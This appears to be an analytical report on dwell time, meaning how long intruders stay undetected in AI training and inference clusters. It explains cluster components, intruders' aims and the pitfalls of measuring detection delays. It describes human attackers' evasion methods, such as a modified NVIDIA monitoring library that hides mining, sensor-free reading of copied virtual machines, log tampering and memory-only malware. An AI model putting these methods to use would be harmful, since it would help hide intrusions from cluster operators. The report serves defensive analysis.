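# How long intruders go undetected in AI computing clusters, and what detects them

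## What an AI cluster consists of and what intruders want from it

An AI computing cluster is a group of computers that work together over a fast network. Organisations use clusters to train AI models, by adjusting a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. A talk at the SoCal Linux Expo in March 2026 put the price of an H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that NVIDIA sells for AI work, at $30,000 to $40,000, and the cost of using one for an hour at $5 to $12. At those prices, the GPUs in a 2,048-GPU cluster would cost about $61 million to $82 million. Some intruders break into clusters to use the hardware, and others to take what is stored there. The time from an intruder's first access until someone discovers the intrusion is called the dwell time. It depends partly on what the intruder does and partly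 on which parts of the cluster anyone is watching.

### One training job, from submission to completion

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a cluster into four zones: access, management, computing and storage. A training job involves all four.

Suppose a university chemist wants to train a model on a collection of molecules. She starts on a login node, a machine where users prove who they are and get a command line. Login nodes are in the access zone, which in the NIST scheme is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. She sends a short request with the program, the number of GPUs and a time limit to the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to the cluster's machines. Slurm and Kubernetes are common schedulers, as is Ray, which AI developers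 use heavily to spread Python programs over many machines. The scheduler runs on a management server, which Ray's users call the head node.

A scheduler's job-submission interface is the network address where it accepts code to run. Anyone who can reach it and pass its checks, if it has any, can use the cluster's hardware. Machines outside the cluster can sometimes reach this interface, although the NIST guide assumes that they can't. Wiz, a cloud-security company, describes a campaign called ShadowRay 2.0 against Ray clusters whose interface accepted jobs from strangers without authentication.

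The chemist then waits for the job to start. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) recorded ten days of use on a university cluster with 319 GPUs in 89 machines. The median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs.

When GPUs become free, the scheduler starts her program on one or more worker machines, also called compute nodes. A worker has ordinary processors (CPUs) and memory, plus a few GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. The program uses a GPU through the driver, which is software in the worker's operating system. Most monitoring tools read the GPU's utilisation, power, temperature and processes through NVML, NVIDIA's management library. The driver and the library are both on the worker, so an intruder who controls that machine can tamper with both.

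Her program probably runs in a container, a bundle of the program and the libraries it needs. The host keeps containers separate, but they all share its kernel, the core of the operating system. With a container, she doesn't have to install anything on the host. Guo and colleagues warn that containers can also hide software, because some auditing tools cannot inspect their contents. Kubernetes starts and stops containers in groups called pods.

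If the job spans several GPUs, each processes its own share of the data, then they exchange results and start again. This traffic uses a separate internal network. On the cluster Sheinberg and colleagues studied, each machine had a 100-gigabit-per-second link for this traffic and a 1-gigabit-per-second link for administration. To save time, machines on such networks often write directly into each other's memory, which can bypass the kernel and any protection it provides.

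The program reads the molecules from shared storage, a file system that the compute nodes share, and saves copies of the half-trained model there as it runs. On most such file systems, the storage servers rely on the compute nodes' operating systems to enforce the access rules, so a rogue machine that manages to connect controls everything in the file system. The job may also carry credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to fetch data from a cloud account or upload results. It may need internet access too, for instance to download a software library. Data that leaves the cluster for outside networks is called egress. Many sites route their largest transfers around the usual firewall because inspection would slow them down.

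When the program finishes, or reaches its time limit (as a third of the jobs in the university sample did), the scheduler takes the GPUs back. It records who ran the job, on which machines and for how long. The NIST guide recommends that operators then clear the GPUs' memory and check the machine before the next user's job starts.

### Clusters that answer customers

An inference cluster has much the same parts, but its main program has no planned end. The program loads a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and runs for as long as customers send requests. These requests come from outside the cluster by design, usually through a gateway, a program that checks the customer's key and forwards the request to a model. The gateway may also hold keys to models that other companies run. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who exploited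 one such gateway, LiteLLM.

The worker pods also hold many credentials. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) lists what an intruder can find in a single inference pod on Microsoft's Kubernetes service: tokens for other services in the cluster, credentials for the systems that build and store the company's software, and an identity with rights over the cloud account. In the intrusion they reconstructed, credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious software package arrived in the pod. Sharma and Sedai both work for Microsoft, which sells security software for this setting. They give no count of comparable cases, so the paper doesn't show how often theft happens this fast.

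### The vocabulary of an intrusion

A CVE number identifies a known flaw in a product and is assigned by a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The most dangerous flaws permit remote code execution, which lets outsiders run programs of their choice on the machine over the network. They may then open a reverse shell, a connection that the victim's machine makes to theirs, through which they type commands.

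An intruder with hundreds of victims controls them through a command-and-control server, a machine that sends instructions to all the compromised hosts and collects their output. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) documents one with a web dashboard, which its operators used to manage hijacked servers running ComfyUI, a program for generating images. The same intruders installed a rootkit, software that alters the operating system or its libraries to hide the intruder's programs and files from the usual listings.

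Lateral movement, an intruder's spread from the first machine to others, typically takes further break-ins in an office network but may take none in a cluster. According to Wiz, the attackers in the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign had the scheduler place their program on every live machine, using a feature that legitimate users rely on. Guo and colleagues note that, depending on how a cluster is configured, administrator rights on one compute node may amount to administrator rights on all of them.

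An alert is a message that monitoring software sends to a person when an event matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern. Detection also depends on that person reading the alert, and people stop reading alerts that are nearly always false.

### What intruders want

An intruder's aim is noisy if pursuing it changes something that someone already measures or pays for, and quiet otherwise.

Cryptomining means running computations that earn cryptocurrency. Intruders earn in proportion to the hardware they use, so they have a reason to use all of it for as long as they can. Such heavy use is conspicuous, but intruders can hide it. *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a campaign in which intruders installed miners through an exposed component of Ray. They concealed the mining with a rootkit and a modified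 copy of NVML, the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools use to read GPU activity.

LLMjacking, the theft of paid model access, is the use of a victim's account with a language-model provider through stolen keys or exposed servers. It is more noticeable on the bill than mining, which drains resources slowly by comparison. Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response arm, saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). In one case, a thief made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in costs. But thieves can go unnoticed before the heavy use begins. One group tested the keys it had collected with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

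Credential theft is hard to notice and, judging by the 86 seconds, sometimes fast. Copying a key uses no noticeable computing power, and Sharma and Sedai point out that the network call a hijacked pod makes to obtain its cloud credentials looks the same as the call a healthy pod makes every day. They also report that 51% of the identities Microsoft observed for such workloads were completely inactive. They consider this a danger because nobody watches those identities, but it could also help defenders, since sudden activity from an inactive identity ought to be easy to spot.

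A thief who wants model weights or training data has to move more data. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Reading such a file attracts little attention on a server whose job is to load it, so any detectable activity comes when the file leaves the cluster. Interest in these targets seems to be growing. Google has reported that attackers go after proprietary AI assets as well as paid services and cloud computing (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) write that one purpose of the cluster security rules NIST published in May 2026 is to safeguard AI models.

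Intruders engaged in long-term espionage are the quietest. They want to read research as it appears, perhaps for years, and would lose that access if discovered, so they have good reason to keep their transfers small. They also have no need to occupy GPUs. Because they are hard to notice, public records probably undercount them.

Sabotage that deletes a storage system is noticeable within minutes, but slight corruption of a training set might never be noticed, because a model that turns out worse than expected has many innocent explanations. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, the draft of the NIST rules (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that operators often cannot run regular integrity checks over an entire parallel file system because it holds too much data.

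One intruder may pursue several of these aims at once. The ShadowRay 2.0 programs searched for cloud and database secrets before spreading through the cluster, and Gund and Maniath also found credential theft alongside mining. So even a noisy intrusion can be hard to detect in full. An operator who finds a miner, deletes it and ends the investigation may have missed a theft completed on the first day. The miner may also come back. The ComfyUI intruders left three separate mechanisms for restoring theirs.

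### Why these clusters are awkward to monitor

People who run or defend clusters give several plausible reasons why an intruder might go undetected in one for a long time. But few people have measured these effects, and some of the available measurements suggest the opposite.

AI clusters routinely run unfamiliar code. On an office network, a defender can list the permitted programs and block the rest. The NIST draft says that such a list may be impractical where users write or compile their own software, since it would need constant updating. Sharma and Sedai say that inference pods download and install software packages thousands of times a day across large production systems, and that security teams have learned to ignore this. If they are right, most teams would ignore the event that began their 86-second intrusion.

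In Sheinberg and colleagues' data from a university cluster, GPU compute use averaged 29%, and half the jobs averaged below 5%. A GPU that ran at full load for a week would have been unusual there, so the data do not support the common claim that a miner would blend in because GPUs run at full load anyway. The cluster may be a poor guide to an AI company's, though, because the data are from autumn 2024 and 95% of the jobs requested only one GPU, whereas a long training run can use thousands. The utilisation figure that most people read, from NVIDIA's standard command-line tool, shows only whether the GPU is doing anything at all. On an A100, an NVIDIA chip with 108 processing units, a job that keeps one unit busy can register as 100%. A mostly idle cluster can therefore look fully loaded on the dashboard, and a miner might go unnoticed on the dashboard even where its real load would be unusual.

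Security measures that slow the machines also meet objections. Guo and colleagues wrote in their 2024 guide that scientific users may value security only to the extent that it does not interfere with research. The later draft allows operators to reduce logging and malware scanning for the sake of performance, and it gives storage and compute nodes, where users' code runs, the lowest priority for logging. It also warns that the data flows at the edge of a cluster can overwhelm standard network monitors.

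Sheinberg and colleagues read their GPUs ten times a second. On a machine with four GPUs, this took about 0.9% of one CPU core and had a negligible effect on the GPUs, and the university's administrators accepted it on a production system. This weakens the objection that monitoring GPUs uses too many resources, but it is little evidence about runtime sensors, which may use more. These are programs on the host that record every process started, file opened and connection made. Storage is also a burden, since 1.5 gigabytes per machine per day adds up to over 130 gigabytes a day for the university's fairly small cluster.

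A related complaint, made by the SoCal Linux Expo speaker, is that security software monitors the CPU and treats the GPU as a black box. He had a stake in this claim because he was building a detection system for GPUs at the time. The gap matters less for mining, which shows up in power and utilisation readings if those readings are accurate, than for malicious code that unpacks itself on the GPU, where a scanner that checks only the CPU side can't detect it.

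Finally, many people share the machines. The university sample had 150 users from 12 departments, and *DeepShare* (2026), a paper on scheduling, describes clusters with many tenants as the main platform for deep-learning research and deployment. Sharing makes unusual activity harder to recognise, because a sociologist and a chemist use the machines differently. It also lets a break-in spread from one user to others. Sharma and Sedai found that GPU machines often run containers with elevated rights because the hardware requires it, so an intruder who takes over one container frequently gains control of the whole machine, including the other containers on it. Sharing can also make measurements harder to trace to a user, depending on the scheduler. Many clusters still give each GPU to one job at a time, so a suspicious reading can be traced directly to a job record and a user's name. Newer schedulers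 place several jobs on the same GPU to use idle capacity, and a total for the chip then no longer shows which job did the work.

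## What dwell time measures and what it leaves out

To measure how much these difficulties delay defenders, investigators calculate each intrusion's dwell time, which is the time from the date of the intruder's first access to the date of discovery.

According to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026), an intruder entered a development cluster at Chainstack, a company that runs blockchain infrastructure, on 26 October 2026. The intruder got in through a copy of the dashboard program Grafana that still had its default administrator password, and reached parts of the systems that serve customers on 29 October. Chainstack detected the intrusion and cut off the access on 31 October, so the dwell time was five days. It would have been two days if counted from when the intruder reached the customer-facing systems.

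### Six intervals on one timeline

Several other intervals are easy to confuse with dwell time. An invented case shows how far apart they can be.

Suppose a software company releases a scheduler on 1 January with a flaw that nobody has noticed. A university installs it on 1 March and leaves the job-submission interface open to the internet. On 10 March a gang starts breaking into clusters through the flaw, and it enters the university's cluster on 20 April. An administrator notices a strange job on 4 May. By 6 May she has shut the gang out of every machine, and on 10 May she closes the interface. The gang attacks its last victim on 30 June. The university announces the break-in on 15 July.

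| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the flaw at first access | 1 January | 20 April | 109 days |
| Exposure window | 1 March | 10 May | 70 days |
| Campaign duration | 10 March | 30 June | 112 days |
| Dwell time | 20 April | 4 May | 14 days |
| Containment time | 4 May | 6 May | 2 days |
| Delay of public disclosure | 4 May | 15 July | 72 days |

The exposure window is the time during which outsiders could have entered, whether or not anyone did. Researchers can often measure it without the owner's help by scanning the internet. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes four such scans between March and May 2026. The security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers that let anyone read their GPU measurements. Hundreds of them ran a version of the monitoring program that outsiders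 could crash, though the scans are not evidence that anyone did.

Campaign duration is how long one group kept attacking, across all its victims. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI servers between December 2025 and January 2026. The servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Because a honeypot's owner is waiting for the intruder, these sessions yield no dwell times. The published dates of the ShadowRay attacks on Ray clusters are also campaign dates.

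The age of a vulnerability depends on whether it is counted from the faulty release, the publication of the flaw or the patch that fixes it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes the intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, estimates that exploitation began on average seven days before a patch existed. Counting from the patch would miss those days. The age of a flaw is also a poor guide to dwell time, because an intruder can enter through a two-year-old flaw and be discovered the next morning.

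Containment time runs from discovery until the intruder has lost access, and serious damage can happen during that time. Grafana Labs, which makes the dashboard program, detected malicious code on its systems on 11 May, the day it first ran there. The company replaced many of the stolen credentials but missed one token. Its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says the theft of its source code began on 14 May, three days after the discovery. The dwell time of less than a day would therefore be a poor measure of how the company fared.

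Some accounts combine dwell time and containment time into one total. The Russian business outlet Инк reported that intruders and engineers at Railway, a cloud platform, struggled for about 26 hours. The attack began on 20 October, Railway had removed the intruders by 21 October, and it first warned customers on 22 October. Without the hour of discovery, nobody can tell how much of the 26 hours was dwell time.

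Disclosure can come much later than detection. Intruders entered the development systems of Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, through a supplier on 24 October, and Инк reports that Fireworks noticed suspicious activity the same day. The company made a public statement on 9 November and, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), notified customers that day. Measuring dwell time from entry to announcement would therefore give 16 days instead of less than one.

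Specialists also make the mistake of including the disclosure delay in dwell time. The security company Trend Micro gave a "dwell time" of about 22 months for a breach at Vercel, a platform for hosting web applications, counting from the first compromise to the public disclosure. Trend Micro also names the lag between detection and notification as a critical risk factor in such breaches, which is a good reason to count that lag separately.

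### How investigators date the first access

The date of discovery is usually clear, because someone read an alert or took a phone call. Investigators have to reconstruct the date of first access, generally by working backwards from the discovery.

At the invented university, investigators would start with the strange job. The scheduler's record shows which account submitted it and when. Login records show the network address that account connected from, and the investigators search every other log for that address. An earlier connection may lead them to a second account, a new key or a program that should not be there, and they search for those in turn. They stop when they find no further trace in older records.

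The oldest trace gives only the latest possible date of first access, because the intruder may have arrived earlier and done nothing that the cluster recorded, or may have deleted the records. Clusters also replace pods and worker machines all the time, and logs stored only on a worker disappear with it. Some systems keep no useful record at all. Northflank, a cloud hosting platform that intruders breached in October 2026, switched on audit logs for every account only after the breach, according to TrustList's *Northflank tells every customer to rotate secrets after a breach*.

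Organisations delete old logs because storage costs money. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard retention period and contrasts it with intrusions of nearly 400 days that used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM. If a victim with 90-day retention discovers such an intruder, the logs from roughly the first 310 days are gone. From the remaining logs, an investigator can establish only that the intrusion lasted at least 90 days. Mistaking the oldest surviving trace for the first access would understate the dwell time by a factor of more than four. Backups, invoices or another company's logs may fill the gap, but only if their owners kept them longer.

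### Five intrusions and what an early observer sees

Suppose intruders break into five clusters on the same day, and the victims discover them after 2, 5, 14, 60 and 400 days. The median, or middle value, is 14 days. The mean, which is the sum divided by five, is 96.2 days.

An observer who collects the known cases on day 30 finds only three of them, and reports a median of 5 days. Her arithmetic is right. Two intruders are still inside their victims' clusters, and nothing in her data points to them. This gap, left by intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, is called censoring. It closes slowly:

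| Day of the count | Known intrusions | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 5 days | 7 days |
| 100 | 4 | 9.5 days | 20.25 days |
| 400 | 5 | 14 days | 96.2 days |

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a study ends with some patients still alive, and they record those patients as having survived at least that long. The observer could do the same if she knew on day 30 that five intrusions had begun. Victims had discovered three of the five by day 14, so the median would have to be 14 days. But she has no list of undiscovered intrusions. Strictly, this is truncation, which is harder to correct because the missing cases do not appear in the data even as unfinished ones.

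Annual surveys have less of this problem than the observer on day 30, because an investigation firm that counts the cases it worked on in a year includes long intrusions that began years earlier. If the number of new intrusions stayed constant and victims eventually discovered all of them, the cases discovered in one year would have the same mix of short and long as intrusions overall. Neither assumption is safe for AI clusters. Attacks on AI platforms appear to be increasing, so many intrusions are recent, and the only recent ones anyone knows about are those that ended quickly. Many of the clusters are also new, and one that opened 18 months ago cannot yet have had a two-year intrusion.

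Even with complete data, the median can mislead. In the example, the median would still be 14 days if the longest intrusion had lasted 61 days or 4,000 instead of 400. That intrusion accounts for 400 of the 481 days that the five intruders went undetected, or 83%. A laboratory that fears espionage should care most about this case, but the median doesn't show how long it lasted. Mandiant's global median for 2025 also happens to be 14 days, while its median for espionage is 122.

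The mean responds to long intrusions, but it depends heavily on how accurately they are dated. If all five victims kept only 90 days of logs and treated the oldest trace as the first access, the 400-day intrusion would be recorded as 90 days and the mean would fall from 96.2 to 34.2 days. The median would not change. Readers would learn more about the long cases from the share of intrusions lasting more than, say, 90 days than from either average, and that share would still be usable if older logs were lost.

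### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose a monitoring program sends an alert on day 3 of an intrusion and nobody reads it until day 40. The dwell time is 40 days, because it runs until a person discovers the intrusion. A victim might prefer to report three days because its tools worked. Publishing both dates would be more useful, since a 37-day gap calls for more staff or fewer false alarms, not better sensors. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) quotes the company's timeline, in which engineers reviewed an alert from Wiz only a minute after it arrived at 11:43 UTC.

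It can also be unclear whether someone who received a warning had discovered the intrusion. Trend Micro's Vercel timeline includes one customer's report that OpenAI told him of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement. He may not have known that the key had leaked from Vercel, in which case he had not discovered the intrusion.

Some intrusions end without being discovered. A rival gang may delete the first gang's miner to have the hardware to itself, or an administrator may reinstall a worker on schedule and erase an intruder she never knew about. Unless someone investigates later, the case has no discovery date and never enters the statistics. These missing cases may well be short, so not every undiscovered intrusion would raise the average if it were counted. If an investigator finds traces months afterwards, the dwell time by the usual definition will be longer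 than the time the intruder had access, and she should report the two separately.

Dwell time is harder to measure for stolen keys, because the thief can use them from outside and never return to the system they came from. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) recounts two cases that Wiz traced. Within 30 minutes of the theft from a hosting platform, someone tested each key with a single request. One key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day until the fourth day, when a burst of about 800,000 calls over 30 hours began. The other was used heavily after seven days. Each case has two victims, and dwell time starts for the platform when the thief first enters it and for the key's owner when the test request is made. An owner who watches only for large bills will probably notice nothing for days.

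Whoever later uses a stolen credential may not be the thief. In Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026), tokens stolen in May were used weeks later in intrusions by what the company believes were different groups. It seems reasonable to start a new count for each victim and each group, provided that the investigator discloses this method. The choice of method matters for Zeabur, another hosting platform. Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) reports that Zeabur thinks credentials stolen in August may have enabled an attack on 14 and 15 October. If Zeabur knew of the theft in August, the October attack was a failure of containment. If it didn't, and the same people came back, the dwell time is at least six weeks.

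Keys can also leak from places the victim does not monitor. SANS, a security-training organisation, describes how an attacker used $600,000 worth of model credits belonging to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The attacker had found an employee's keys in an app on the employee's personal cloud machine. METR's logs could at best show when the attacker started using the keys, and the date of the break-in would have to come from the employee's machine.

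Finally, an authorised user may misuse the cluster. If the chemist from the earlier example runs a miner under the name of a molecule model, there is no unauthorised entry to count from, so the natural starting point is the first mining job. Mandiant's data also include North Korean IT workers who get hired for remote work under false identities. Their first access is presumably their first working day. The 122-day median combines their cases with espionage, so it measures something somewhat different from how long a break-in goes unnoticed.

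### The NVIDIA Brev incident

Brev is NVIDIA's cloud platform for developers to rent and access machines with GPUs. In autumn 2026 NVIDIA wrote to some customers about a security incident there. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* dates the unauthorised activity from 4 to 20 October, a span of 16 days that may not be the same as the dwell time.

In the passages of the notice that Tom's Hardware quotes, NVIDIA confirmed an incident and told recipients that their information "may have been affected". This information included an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to a remote machine. NVIDIA had replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence of misuse. It did not explain how the intruders got in.

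Nothing in these accounts identifies 20 October as the date of discovery. NVIDIA may have noticed the intruders and removed them that day, in which case the dwell time is 16 days if they arrived on 4 October. It may have noticed them earlier and taken until 20 October to remove them, which would make the dwell time shorter. Or the intruders may have stopped on their own and NVIDIA may have found the traces later, which would make it longer. This last possibility has a precedent at GFN.am, the Armenian partner that runs NVIDIA's game-streaming service there. Daily Security Review's *NVIDIA GeForce NOW Breach Exposes Armenian Users’ Data* puts the compromise between 20 and 26 March 2026, but the consultancy S-RM (2026) writes that the breach went undetected for nearly two months, much longer than those six days of activity.

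The starting date is also uncertain, because it could be the day of first access or only the oldest trace in the logs. The Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu wrote in *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026) only that attackers may have had access between the two dates. Its article appeared on 4 November, so NVIDIA must have discovered the intrusion by then. If the first access was on 4 October, the dwell time was at most 31 days, but if it was earlier, the public record sets no upper limit.

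To settle the matter, NVIDIA would have to publish when someone first recognised the intrusion and when the intruder first gained access, with the evidence for the access date, including how far back the logs went. Knowing who discovered the intrusion would also help. Tom's Hardware attributes the activity dates to users' reports in one sentence and to an investigation in its headline. If users did raise the alarm, this was a case of external notification. TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026) shows that such details can be reported briefly. An intruder used stolen credentials on Rackspace's platform early on 17 November, and the company learned of it from a customer a day later.

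Brev's customers need to work out when any intrusions into their own machines began and ended. Anyone who used a stolen key to enter a customer's machine began a separate intrusion there, and replacing the key would not necessarily have ended it. For incidents involving SSH keys, an analyst cited by Tom's Hardware advises looking for unauthorised keys and other ways an intruder could get back in. By 4 November, a customer who kept logs for 30 days had lost the records from 4 October.

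## How long intruders stay undetected in comparable systems

Mandiant reports the median dwell time in its own investigations for every year from 2011 to 2025. The victims are organisations of many kinds, most of which presumably have nothing like an AI cluster, so these figures are only a starting point for an estimate. Spies who hide on devices that cannot run security software are an extreme case, and have stayed there for more than a year on average.

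### Mandiant's investigations of 2025

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* covers targeted attacks that the company's consultants investigated in 2025. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days worldwide, up from 11 in 2024. Victims discovered 52% of the intrusions themselves. Outside parties, such as police forces and security companies, alerted them to another 34%, and the attackers announced the remaining 14%, usually with a ransom note.

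Mandiant's full report breaks the median down further. Figures in this table are in days, and a dash means Mandiant gives no 2024 figure for that group.

| Intrusions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 14 |
| Discovered by the victim | 10 | 9 |
| Reported by an outside party | 11 | 25 |
| Announced by the attacker | 5 | 7 |
| Ransomware | – | 9 |
| Espionage | – | 122 |
| North Korean IT workers | – | 122 |
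| Americas | 10 | 12 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 27 | 20 |
| Japan and Asia-Pacific | 6 | 15 |

The median time undetected was 122 days for espionage cases and also 122 days for the IT-worker cases. In several of the IT-worker cases, the employer noticed nothing for more than a year.

The increase from 11 to 25 days for intrusions reported by outsiders is probably smaller than it looks. Mandiant's long-running series has only two categories, internal and external, and counts ransom notes as external. The 2024 figure of 11 days therefore seems to include attackers who announced themselves within days, while the 2025 figure of 25 days (26 in one chart) seems to exclude them.

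Judging by how its percentages round, the full report appears to cover 412 investigations, a total that fits all 17 industry shares and all six bands of dwell time. The regional samples are much smaller. The figures for Japan and Asia-Pacific fit about 51 cases, and the median dwell time there rose from 6 to 15 days in a single year. Mandiant thinks the rise reflects stealthy intrusions, including some for espionage and some by gangs that watched a victim for months before diverting a payment. A median for AI clusters based on a few dozen known cases would probably swing by similar amounts.

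### Why the median rose in 2025

Mandiant attributes the three extra days largely to long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers. In the blog post that announced the report, Kutscher wrote instead that the rise "likely reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". If Mandiant simply investigated more spies than in the year before, an ordinary company's chance of noticing an ordinary intruder may not have changed, whereas better evasion by intruders in general would make every defender's job harder.

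The spread of dwell times helps a little in choosing between them. It shows the percentage of each year's investigations that fell into each band:

| Dwell time | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 15.0 | 45.1 | 41.5 |
| 8 to 30 days | 16.0 | 17.6 | 20.1 |
| 31 days to 6 months | 36.0 | 23.9 | 26.7 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 13.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| More than 1 year | 19.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

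The share of intrusions lasting over six months fell from 13.4% in 2024 to 11.6% in 2025. The share of mid-length intrusions grew, including in the band that contains the 122-day median. Espionage groups also rose from 8% to 16% of the groups that Mandiant encountered. Victims discovered a larger share of intrusions themselves, and did so a day sooner, which would be odd if intruders in general had become harder to detect. A change in the mix of cases therefore looks like the better explanation.

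The change was also small. The share discovered within a week fell by 3.6 percentage points, or about 15 of 412 cases. Few cases lie near the median, so moving a few from one side of it to the other shifts it by days, and a three-day difference means little.

The long-term change is far larger. The median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 205 in 2014, 101 in 2017, 56 in 2019, 24 in 2020 and a low of 10 in 2023. Better monitoring by victims may explain part of the fall, since the median time they took to discover intrusions themselves dropped from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025. But the share of intrusions they discovered themselves does not follow the overall median. It was 62% in 2017, when the median was 101 days, and 37% in 2022, when the median was 16.

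The median time to discovery fell more for victims notified by outsiders, from 320 days in 2015 to 19 in 2022. This series counts ransom notes as external notification, so part of the fall presumably comes from attackers who wanted to be noticed. Mandiant's figures don't show how large that part is, but it can't be very large for 2025, because ransomware accounted for only 13% of investigations that year. Excluding those cases lowers the share of intrusions discovered within 30 days from 61.6% to 59.2%, though the second figure still includes some extortion without ransomware.

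Ransomware intruders went undetected for a median of 12 days when victims discovered them and five days when the attackers announced themselves with a ransom note. In the second group, nobody knows how long the victims' monitoring would have taken to detect the intruder without the note. An intruder who mines cryptocurrency or reads research has no reason to send a note, so that intruder would probably go undetected for longer under monitoring of the same quality.

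### Systems that cannot run a runtime sensor

Most of Mandiant's advice is for defenders who have runtime sensors, sold as endpoint detection and response. These sensors cannot run on many network appliances, such as the devices through which staff connect from home, or on hypervisors, the programs that run several virtual machines on one physical computer.

BRICKSTORM, the hidden access program mentioned earlier, was made for such places. According to Mandiant, a group that Google calls UNC6201 and links to China installed it on a network appliance and probably captured administrators' passwords there. The group used these passwords to log in to the server that manages the victim's virtual machines. It then copied the machines that held passwords and other secrets, and read the copies without turning them on. Security software inside a virtual machine runs only when the machine is on, so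 no alert went out.

Intruders can avoid sensors in a similar way in an AI cluster if its storage servers trust any machine that connects. They can use a machine without a sensor to read a model's weights from storage, without going through the workers that have sensors.

M-Trends 2026 reports that cases involving BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM* gives the same average from Google's original 2025 announcement, which attributed the campaign to another group, UNC5221. Because the averages are identical, M-Trends 2026 may be repeating the older calculation without adding later cases.

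The 393 days are an average, although they are often compared with the 14-day median. As in the five-cluster example, a few long cases may have raised the average well above the median for the same cases. But the individual dwell times are probably too short, because investigators who cannot find how the intruders got in have to count from the oldest trace. SecurityWeek reports that in many cases the intrusion had lasted so long that investigators had difficulty establishing the entry point, although in at least one case they believe it was a flaw in an Ivanti product that had no patch yet.

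Some organisations keep logs for 360 days, four times the usual 90, but Mandiant points out that even 360 days is too short to cover the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Detailed records from runtime sensors typically go back only 7 to 30 days, although the alerts are often kept for 180 days or more.

Missing sensors may not account for all 393 days, because the group that chose unmonitored devices also used valid passwords and kept its activity to a minimum. A careless group might have been detected within a week on the same appliance, and this group might have lasted months on a well-monitored server. We cannot separate the effect of missing sensors from the effect of the intruders' skill in these cases, because skilled spies choose unmonitored machines on purpose.

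Three other espionage campaigns in Mandiant's report also included intrusions that lasted several years. In one of them, a group with suspected links to Iran kept access to organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for periods ranging from months to more than two years.

Another case is technically the closest to a cluster because it involved Linux, which clusters generally run. The intruders, whom Mandiant suspects of working for a state, removed their entries from the login and audit logs and changed the dates on files they had touched. They also deleted their programs from disk after starting them, leaving them only in memory, on machines that administrators rarely restarted. They remained undetected for years, partly because there were few runtime sensors and network logging was restricted.

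How well this would work in an AI cluster depends on the machine. Restarting a worker between jobs would end a program that exists only in memory. Login nodes, head nodes and storage servers tend to run for long periods because everyone depends on them, and an inference server may run for as long as customers send requests. The falsified records matter less if machines immediately send their logs elsewhere, because an intruder on the worker cannot alter the copy. Mandiant recommends doing this and setting an alert for when a machine stops sending logs.

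### From Mandiant's clients to AI clusters

Mandiant has no category for AI computing. High-tech companies were its largest group of victims in 2025, with 17% of investigations. The full report mentions intruders who targeted companies developing AI or stole credentials for AI applications, but not how many there were or how long they stayed. It is tempting to borrow the global median and say that intruders in AI clusters go undetected for about two weeks. That requires four assumptions:

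- The victims are similar to Mandiant's clients.
- Their clusters have about as many sensors as the networks Mandiant investigates, and somebody reads the alerts.
- The intruders want similar things and make similar amounts of noise.
- The intrusions that someone discovered are typical of all intrusions.

Mandiant's clients can pay for long investigations. If it spent 500,000 hours on 412 cases, the average case took about 1,200 hours, or seven months of one person's work. A university department that finds a cryptocurrency miner on a GPU server will probably just reinstall the server, and Mandiant will never see the case. If such departments find miners quickly, the missing cases make Mandiant's median detection time too high as an estimate for clusters.

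But a department that can't afford such an investigation may not be able to afford much monitoring either, and the sample omits both the intrusions it discovers late and those it never notices. Mandiant says that business units that make their own infrastructure decisions can introduce systems that lack security tools and appear in no central inventory. A research group that buys its own GPU servers would be an example. For such places, the true figure is more likely above two weeks than below. A large AI company with its own security team could detect intruders faster than Mandiant's average client, so a median that pooled it with university departments would describe neither.

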